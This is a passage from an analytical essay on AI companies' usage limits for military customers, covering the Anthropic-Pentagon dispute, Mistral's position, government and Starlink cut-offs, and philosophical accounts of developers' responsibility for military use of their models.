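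Amodei was more explicit about the developer's special knowledge in an interview with CBS News. According to Pirate Wires, he said that the law had not caught up and that for now the developers are the ones who see the technology. A developer trains the model, tests it before release and learns how it fails for thousands of customers, while an army sees mainly its own use. But his February statement contains no failure rates or test results, so readers had to take the central claim on trust.

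People with military experience supported the claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who worked on Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings", though he wrote that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side (Fortune, 2026). He also said it was "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, in remarks that Marcus republished in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

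In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz agreed that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models. He said this was also why the Pentagon was neither using them this way nor talking about doing so. His remark also supports the case for deferring to a defence ministry, because if the Pentagon had reached the same conclusion by itself, it hardly needed a supplier's ban.

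One argument for deference is that armies test their own weapons, and the U.S. Department of Defense says it requires extensive testing of every one. Military testers can try a weapon against decoys, jamming and bad weather, which an AI company rarely can. A chatbot's mistakes are also weak evidence of how a small model trained only to recognise vehicles will perform. On this view, a developer should tell the testers what it knows and let them decide.

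The reply depends on the quality of the testing. In 2023 Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that no autonomous weapon had gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09, either because none had qualified or because officials had granted waivers. *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, April 2026) concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to support modernisation. Language models are also unusually hard to test, because they accept almost any input and each update can change their behaviour.

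Amodei's argument therefore supports letting a manufacturer refuse to sell its own product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely, but not giving it a veto over autonomous weapons. The manufacturer should reconsider if good tests prove it wrong, and it has to keep its evidence current. Amodei was writing about the models of February 2026, and Anthropic released stronger ones within months.

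Concerns about reliability can't justify the exclusion of mass surveillance, since a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance worse. Amodei defended that exclusion by appealing to democratic values, on which a developer has no special expertise.

Mensch partly accepts the argument from technical knowledge, because he says Mistral has a duty to explain how reliable its tools are. He has not said what Mistral would do if a ministry used the model against its advice.

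### The American order to cut off foreign users

Mistral's marketing relies more on the danger that a supplier will cut off its customer. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry in May that letting foreign AI become embedded in the French armed forces would create an "irreparable" dependence. A month later, he could point to an order from Washington as an example.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the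 law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Mythos was valuable and worrying because it could find vulnerabilities and exploit them by itself.

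The letter relied on a new legal basis. It required a licence for using software over a network without receiving the underlying technology, although the Commerce Department had long held that such use was not an export. In a second letter, on 26 June, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos but did not mention exemptions for Fable. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure.

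Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes the loss of foreign access to Mythos as temporary. Mensch told her the loss was "a validation" of Mistral's warnings to customers that they should own the technology so that nobody can turn it off overnight. Many Europeans had little to lose. AFP reported that major European banks had no access to Mythos in May. None of these accounts describes an army losing a system it was using in combat.

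The case shows that a foreign government can abruptly cut off access to a model that runs on its own companies' computers. It is poor evidence against usage limits, because they played no part in it. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, and an American company with no such limits would have had to comply too.

### Starlink over Ukraine in 2022

The Starlink case is closer to what Mensch warns about, because a company's owner reportedly made the decision. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, for communications, drones and artillery.

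Reuters (2025) reported that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said an encirclement at the town of Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

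The length of the outage is unclear because one witness remembered several hours and another several days. The three sources believed Musk was afraid that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear that some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing".

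In a better-known case, Musk said he had refused a request to extend Starlink coverage to the port of Sevastopol in Crimea, as DW's *Musk defends Starlink decision on Crimea strike* (2023) reports. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk switched off coverage near the Crimean coast to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, but there had been no coverage there. Isaacson corrected his account, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

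Musk declined to provide a service at Sevastopol, but at Kherson he reportedly withdrew one in the middle of a battle, which is much harder to defend. Ukrainian commanders could have planned around a gap they knew about, but the troops near Kherson did not know whether they were facing a fault, sabotage or something else. If the Reuters account is right, Musk changed the course of an operation without telling the army fighting it. Kherson is the best case for Senator Jack Reed's view, reported by Fortune (2023), that no private citizen "can have the last word" on American national security.

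### What would have protected the customer

The two cut-offs had different causes, so different precautions would have helped.

| | Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Starlink at Kherson, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision? | The US government | Musk, according to three sources |
| Would the customer's own copy have helped? | Yes, until it needed updates | No, since the service needs SpaceX's satellites |
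| Would a supplier's promise not to interfere have helped? | No | Yes, if the supplier kept it |
| Would a second supplier have helped? | Yes | Yes, but no equal existed |

A ministry that runs Mistral's models on its own servers is well protected against both kinds of cut-off, and a contract that ruled out a particular use would not weaken that protection.

A second supplier also helps. After Anthropic asked about the Maduro raid, Michael imagined that a guardrail or a refusal might leave troops at risk "for the next fight", according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He then went to OpenAI, xAI and Google, saying, "I need redundancy". An army with several suppliers has less to fear from any one company's conditions. If France relied on Mistral alone, it would be safer than if it relied on an American company, but it would still be at risk because it depended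 on a single supplier.

Nolan points out that Mistral itself still relies partly on American chips and cloud computing. Its new data centre near Paris will have 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Clubic. The US government couldn't switch off a model on a French military server, but it could make it harder for Mistral to train the next one. For foreign customers such as Singapore, the French government is the one that might order a halt.

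Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of AMIAD, told the French Ministry of the Armed Forces that sovereignty requires mastery of the technology, through people who also know how to develop it. This is a stricter test than buying from a French company. It implies that the ministry's own engineers matter at least as much as its choice of supplier.

### Mythos and the French army's code

Mensch warned against letting Mythos scan the French army's code because he thought the army would come to depend on the model and could hardly reverse that dependence. He also claimed that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

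These two claims are in tension. If other models do the job equally well, the army could change supplier whenever it wanted. If Mythos is better, staying independent would cause the army to miss some flaws, and an enemy with a stronger model might find them first. Nolan judges that Mistral's models were not competitive with the best American ones in August.

A code scan also differs from a satellite link because a flaw the army has fixed stays fixed even if Washington later withdraws the model. The army would grow more dependent only if it needed a new scan for every change to its software and let its own skills decline. Mensch has a stronger argument if the worry is secrecy, since a list of weaknesses in French military software would be extremely valuable to any foreign state. That is a reason to keep the code away from outsiders whether or not Anthropic restricts how armies use its models.

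### A democratic customer that changes course

The one ethical decision Mensch reserves for Mistral is which customers to accept. Mistral can use it to keep its engineers and best models away from governments that already have a record of abuse. But customers tend to find new uses for the AI after the sale. When Mensch announced a forthcoming agreement with Luxembourg's defence ministry, he told Paperjam that the initial purpose was "internal equipment and productivity", but later purposes may be quite different.

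Suppose Mistral signs a three-year contract with the defence ministry of a democratic country. The ministry runs the model on its own servers and uses it to translate intercepted foreign messages. Halfway through the contract, voters elect a government that accuses opposition groups of working for a foreign power. Parliament allows the military to monitor these groups, and the ministry starts feeding their messages to the same model.

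Mistral's vetting did not fail here. The customer was legitimate when it signed, and the new use is lawful in the customer's country unless a court strikes the law down. The model still translates as it did before, so Mistral may not learn of the new use until a journalist reports it. Mistral could then end its support, but the copy on the ministry's servers would keep working.

Mensch's rule is meant to keep companies out of politics, but it would also push Mistral further into it. If Mistral may judge customers but not uses, it can object to a government spying on the opposition with its product only by concluding that the government is no longer fit to be a customer. That is a much bigger political judgement than saying that the product is not for such spying.

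If the contract had excluded domestic surveillance, the ministry would have had to break it or ask for a change, and Mistral could have left without judging the whole government.

A similar case arose in the United States after Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He began to examine Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, found the terms too restrictive and tried to have them removed. He succeeded in that the Pentagon found other suppliers. But because the limits were in writing, he had to ask for their removal, and Congress and the public learned what the Pentagon wanted. If the contracts had set no limits, the Pentagon could have changed how it used Claude without anyone outside noticing.

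A country can also change course because it is invaded. The new government might then urgently need AI in weapons that a peacetime contract had excluded, and it would resent having to negotiate with a company during a war. A supplier should therefore prohibit only uses it would refuse even to a country under invasion. Surveillance of peaceful political opponents is a good candidate for prohibition. Fully autonomous weapons are a harder case, since Amodei himself thinks democracies may eventually need them.

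### The charge of selective limits

Critics of Anthropic say its limits are too selective to be principled. Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer who commanded a battalion task force in Iraq, makes this case in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). He argues that the company was comfortable supplying AI for a campaign against Iran that struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours, but then drew the line at autonomous targeting and domestic spying. He calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He also accuses Amodei of predicting mass unemployment from AI while building it as fast as possible.

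The point about jobs has little bearing on weapons, since a company may be right to refuse to put its product in a drone even if it was wrong to sell an office version so quickly. The point about Iran is more serious. According to Ma, AI was helping the military identify potential targets rapidly, and hurried human approval can come close to full autonomy.

Khlaaf makes a similar criticism but wants stricter rules. She argues that the companies' "red lines" distract from how inaccurate generative AI is. She says it often gets only about half its answers right and is poorly suited to targeting even when a human makes the decision. If Amodei is worried about reliability, he should explain why a model too unreliable to choose a target is reliable enough to recommend one.

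Anthropic has part of an answer. A person who checks a recommendation can catch some of the errors, and a fully autonomous weapon has no such check. The company has also never claimed to oppose war. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supports all lawful national security uses apart from "two narrow exceptions". Such narrow limits look selective, but they are inconsistent only if Anthropic's reasons for them apply equally to something it permits. Those reasons may well apply to hurried target approval, and they certainly apply to mass surveillance of foreigners if the objection is to surveillance as such.

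Neither criticism is a reason to prefer Mensch's position. A company that sets no limits avoids inconsistency, but it also permits uses that Rutter himself says raise "profound questions". Mistral is selective too, since it restricts what customers may do with its penetration-testing tool.

Rutter proposes replacing the rules in private contracts with binding standards set by a standing panel of industry, military, legal and civil society representatives. The standards would include a minimum of human control over lethal force. This would meet Michael's objection that companies are writing public policy, but only if governments gave the panel real authority.

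Congress could also legislate directly. In June 2026 Senator Chris Coons introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* with Reed, who had objected to Musk having the last word. The bill would write into law how the Pentagon reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI. It would bind only the American military, so a French supplier such as Mistral would still have to decide what to put in its contracts.

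## Are a model's developers morally responsible for its military use?

A developer can leave a decision to a defence ministry and still share responsibility for the result. Someone who sells a car to a buyer they know means to run somebody over is partly to blame when it happens, even though the buyer does the driving. An AI model's developers are in a similar position, and their share of the blame can range from almost none to nearly as much as the soldiers'.

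An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), published while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's terms, treated moral responsibility and the right to a veto as one issue. It argued that elected leaders and their appointees "bear the moral and political responsibility for the use of force", and that the makers of radar and jet engines never had a veto. This is a fair argument against a veto, but a minister's responsibility to voters doesn't cancel an engineer's responsibility for knowingly helping with a crime. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a paper about the written principles on which Anthropic trains its public models, objects to leaving the use of AI for identifying bombing targets to "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". One can agree with that and still hold the chief executive responsible for what the company sells.

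Responsibility also includes credit for good outcomes. If a model helps an army shoot down missiles aimed at a city, its developers deserve some of the credit.

### Is a model a neutral tool?

Many people think of technology as neutral and hold only its users responsible. A knife can cut bread or kill, and people don't blame its maker for a murder. Mistral leans towards this view in its usage policy, which includes the principle that technology should be "as neutral as possible". The view suits general-purpose tools best. An army and a hospital can use the same language model to summarise reports, and its developers can't foresee most of what either will ask.

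The political theorist Langdon Winner disagreed in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that a device's design can settle an issue in a community, and gave the example of low bridges on Long Island that kept buses, and therefore poorer New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story, but a bridge too low for buses keeps bus passengers out, whatever its builder intended. Winner also thought that some technologies require, or at least suit, particular political relationships. For instance, no state can safely keep an atom bomb without a strict chain of command.

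A language model's developers also choose, before anyone uses it, what it learns from, which requests it declines and whether to publish its weights. Some go further and train a separate model for armed forces. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that Anthropic told TIME its models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as its public ones. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A company that trains a model differently for soldiers can hardly claim that it had no particular user in mind.

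The neutral view fits a small model on a drone even less well. Such a model recognises only the categories its developers trained it to recognise. If they included trucks but not ambulances, it may report an ambulance as a truck, however careful the commander is. Someone also has to choose how confident the model must be before it reports a target. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a similar choice in a system that looks for lung cancer. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms, which frighten patients but don't kill them. On an armed drone, a false alarm may be a family car mistaken for a military vehicle. No setting is neutral, because a setting that misses fewer targets risks killing more civilians.

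People in the industry seem to recognise the difference between the two models. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews in which nobody from an AI firm called the ethics of military work an absolute deal breaker. But the interviewees distinguished products with civilian uses from products meant for combat, and one would probably stop at "things of a uniquely military capability". It is sensible for developers to be more careful with combat products, but they should also care how armies use general-purpose models, because a model that writes marketing emails can also be used to choose a hundred buildings to bomb.

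### When nobody seems to be to blame

The philosopher Matthias began with how we ordinarily hold people responsible for what machines do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a fault. The manufacturer hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what to expect.

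This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. Nobody ordered the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias called such cases a "responsibility gap". He thought society must either accept the gap or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

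In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers could not foresee this, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so an army should not use a weapon if typically nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

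Sparrow thought that if a manufacturer has made clear that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. This is plausible for an honest warning about a rare fault, but much less so if the manufacturer knows that the weapon can't tell soldiers from farmers and sells it with a warning to that effect. Similarly, Mensch's duty to advise would pass responsibility to the ministry only to the extent that the advice was complete and somebody there understood it.

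Today's language models fit the theory imperfectly. An army normally runs a fixed version, which doesn't learn from use between updates. It is still unpredictable because, as Matthias pointed out, developers can test a neural network but can't read off what it has learned. Developers can't foresee a particular false answer, but they know that their models give false answers, and roughly when. That is enough foresight to make them responsible for selling a model for work in which such errors kill people.

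Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer the most detailed reply to Sparrow. They compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are also partly autonomous. A warlord who arms children can't predict every killing but is plainly responsible for all of them, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it.

Simpson and Müller then turn to the engineers and ask who is to blame when a bridge collapses. Engineers and regulators agree on how much a bridge must withstand, its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses under a load within that level, the engineer may be to blame, perhaps along with the inspector. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, possibly nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger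 bridge could do more good elsewhere.

The safety of some products has to be judged statistically. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe, but the rate among thousands of patients does. An AI weapon is similar, so a single wrong target wouldn't prove that its developers had failed, but a rate of wrong targets above the agreed limit would.

There is no properly agreed level of tolerable error for military AI. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, write that common standards for testing it don't yet exist. Until they do, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it met them, and has to judge for itself how much error is tolerable. Simpson and Müller give governments the duty to regulate the design of AI weapons.

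Other philosophers look for the responsible person inside the army. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility through the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects Sparrow's premise, arguing that it is incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't morally responsible for them.

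These replies show that the gap is rare with present technology. But they don't show that the supplier is blameless, because more than one person can be fully to blame for the same thing. If two people push a car off a cliff together, for example, each is fully to blame.

Sparrow also noticed that keeping a human in charge doesn't remove the problem. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to act on a display in which software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it seems harsh to blame only the pilot, who had no way to check. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever built, tested and bought the display. Mistral's work on combining battlefield data for commanders is closer to this case than to the rogue aircraft.

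### Too many people to blame

When many people share responsibility, each may feel that it belongs to somebody else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "many hands" problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing safety hardware, weak testing and poor handling of complaints all contributed, so no single person's mistake explained the injuries. Nissenbaum also criticised software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them, as Mistral and most other developers do in their licences.

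A drone strike could have more contributors than the Therac-25 accidents did. One company may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a manufacturer may build it into the drone. Ministry officials then test and buy the drone, and a commander orders the mission. Each could truthfully say that the strike would not have happened without the others.

Splitting responsibility between developers and military users can go wrong even if everyone involved means well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. As a result, nobody who understands the weapon expects to answer for it. Mensch's division of labour runs this risk, and advice to the ministry reduces the risk only if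 it reaches the officers who use the tool.

Conn and Bode want to hold more people accountable during a military AI system's research, design, testing and purchase, because people have the most control over it then and the least once it is operating. They recommend a framework from a research group of the engineering association IEEE, which divides a system's life into nine stages and five continuing activities in which human decisions matter. They also note that many engineers don't know the law of war and many lawyers don't know how the technology works. A company could act on these points fairly cheaply by recording who accepted which risk and why. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) finds a similar weakness where designers hand over to deployers and deployers to users, and favours overlapping responsibilities.

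A second answer is to blame the group. According to a reader's notes on *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots*, the philosopher Isaac Taylor argues that we may hold a loosely organised group responsible if doing so pushes it to become capable of responsibility, much as parents do with children. Taylor had the whole military-industrial complex in mind. A company such as Mistral is an easier case because its managers can already make decisions in its name.

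Employees can still be responsible when their company is to blame. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that an engineer at a company whose algorithm the Israeli army uses to target civilians has a personal duty to resist or blow the whistle if the system facilitates genocide. Israel denies committing genocide, but the argument would apply to any army. Such a duty is hard to fulfil because engineers often can't find out how customers use a product. One developer interviewed for *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* worried that drones might become killing machines and admitted, "I don't know even how to defend that, because I still do it".

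Pope Leo also spreads responsibility widely in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He writes that technology is "never neutral", since the people who design it, pay for it, make rules for it and use it all shape its character (quoted in CommBox, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*). The Indian Express reports that he wants the strictest ethical constraints on developing AI for war, and holds its creators responsible as well as those in power. In March, fourteen Catholic scholars had made a related argument in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that in a just war a human must judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares noncombatants, so autonomous weapons could never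 meet the requirements (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). This is stricter than Anthropic's own objection, which is about reliability. The scholars, who did not claim to speak for the Church, called the company's limits a matter of "responsibility rather than obstruction". Their argument is weakest where a commander has already judged what an autonomous weapon may attack in a small area for a short time, because that is also a human judgement, though a less specific one than they require.

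### What raises a supplier's share

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin describe how blame for helping with someone else's wrong comes in degrees. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), their summary of their own work, defines complicity as an actual or potential contribution to another person's wrong. People who plan and carry out the wrong together are more than accomplices, since each bears full responsibility.

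Someone who knows about a wrong and about their own contribution to it is an accomplice, even if they don't want the wrong to happen, according to the reader's notes *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*. French courts take much the same view of criminal complicity, and they don't convict people who were only careless. But the moral standard also covers people who should have known, according to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, another summary of the book. A supplier that never asked how an army used its model might therefore be legally innocent and still deserve blame.

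The same summary gives their formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here B is how bad the main wrong is, and C is how much the accomplice contributed, including how essential the help was, how close it came to the act and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew about the wrong and their contribution to it. Because R multiplies everything else, someone who helped at gunpoint or in excusable ignorance deserves no blame. A supplier that only wanted the money can still be guilty, even though its S is zero.

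Nobody can measure these quantities, and a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, fairly calls the framework "a bit clunky". It is still useful for comparing cases. To keep the badness of the crime constant, suppose that in every case an army deliberately bombs a column of refugees with the help of an AI model.

If the army downloaded an open-weights model, the developers are only distantly connected to the attack. They didn't know that this army was a user, and it could probably have downloaded a similar model from somebody else. They are like a researcher whose improvements to facial recognition later help a police state. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the researcher contributes to the harm but may not be to blame for it. The developers are still accountable for deciding to publish the model. They knew that some users would be dangerous and that they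 could never take the model back, so they needed good reasons to think that its benefits justified the risk. That judgement is easier to defend for a model that drafts letters than for one that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

If the supplier fine-tuned the model for the ministry, its engineers' responsibility depends largely on the task. Those who adapted it to find targets contributed far more to the bombing than those who adapted it to schedule repairs, who contributed very little, and they had more opportunity to learn what the army was like. The harshest comparison in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* is with consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, whom the summary treats as full partners in the wrong. Engineers who fine-tuned a model knowing that it would pick out refugees would be in the same position. If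 the army had a good record and nothing about the task was suspicious, engineers would deserve little or no blame, because Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what people could reasonably expect at the time.

A model built for a weapon contributes most to an attack and is closest to it, since its output may be the last step before the explosion. Its developers also know that its purpose is to help kill people. But killing in war isn't always wrong, and if the army used the weapon only lawfully and in self-defence, the developers wouldn't be complicit in any wrong. In the refugee case, they would bear serious responsibility if they had warning signs about the army. If the bombing was a mistake caused by their model, they would be responsible for their own negligence rather than complicit in the army's wrongdoing.

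A model's closeness to the weapon can be a misleading guide to how much it contributed to the deaths. A language model at headquarters that compiled the target list may have contributed more than the small model that steered each missile to its coordinates.

### If someone else would supply it

Suppliers often defend themselves by arguing that the army would get the technology anyway. They have some evidence for this, since eight other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within about two months of its break with Anthropic.

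If an army could have found another supplier, the company's help was less essential, which lowers its contribution in Lepora and Goodin's terms but doesn't reduce it to nothing. If being replaceable removed all responsibility, a company that supplied a model would bear none whenever a competitor would have supplied one instead. A hired killer could use the same excuse if other killers were available. The replacement may also come later or do the job worse, in which case refusing would make a difference.

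The philosopher Bernard Williams tested a stronger version of the defence in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. But if he refuses, his family will suffer, and the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

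Williams thought that George should not take the job, though he obviously should if only consequences matter. Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people will do if we don't. In his view, asking George to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful is an attack on George's integrity.

A company has no conscience to protect in quite this sense, but its employees do. The Google staff who protested against classified work were in something like George's position, although they had better job prospects. An AI company can also use the older chemist's argument to George, that a scrupulous supplier is better than the one that would replace it. But George would improve matters only by working with less zeal than his rival, and a supplier likewise has to do something its rivals wouldn't, such as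 refusing certain tasks or testing more thoroughly. Mistral can cite its advice and the designers who try to keep users alert, but no published limit on what the French army does with its models.

Companies also have a reason to find this defence convincing, since it lets them take the money. When the Vatican presented the encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah admitted that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers (US bishops' conference, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

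Others also may not always build what one company refuses to build. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, in which many states agreed to give up a useful weapon. That example has since weakened, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty out of fear of Russia.

### What refusing can cost

Those five countries left because they thought it had become too dangerous to do without a weapon, and one can make the same argument to an AI company. If a supplier withholds a capable tool from an army defending its country, the invader may take more towns and kill more people in them. If the tool would have made attacks more precise, the army may hit civilians it could have spared. The harm from refusing to sell is as real as the harm from selling, although nobody is likely to trace these deaths back to the company that refused.

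Even opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of this. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) concedes that developing fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent may become necessary, and asks in what extreme circumstances it would be unethical to discourage them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow took seriously the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in some settings, such as at sea or under water, where there may be few civilians to hit.

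The claim that precision spares civilians needs evidence in each case. A more accurate weapon kills fewer bystanders per attack, but an army that can find targets faster may also attack many more of them, so total bystander deaths can rise. A supplier that relies on this claim ought to ask its customer for figures on civilian harm, which is difficult if it claims no right to look into how the customer uses its products.

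A company also can't consistently claim both that lives depend on its model and that someone else would supply the technology if it refused. If another company would immediately offer an equally good model, a refusal leaves nobody defenceless. But if the army would be weaker without this supplier, the supplier's help is essential, and so is its contribution to anything the army does wrong with the model.

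Williams would add that failing to prevent a death is not the same as helping to cause one. That is right, but it is a weak defence for a company that refuses to help a country under invasion when the risk of abetting a crime is small. In such a case supplying the army may well be the better choice, even if a few of its units may misuse the model. Lepora and Goodin write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and the review of their book gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. But they think that someone who contributes to a wrong for good reasons must still answer for it. A supplier would have to explain why it sold the model, which misuses it expected and what it did to make them less likely.
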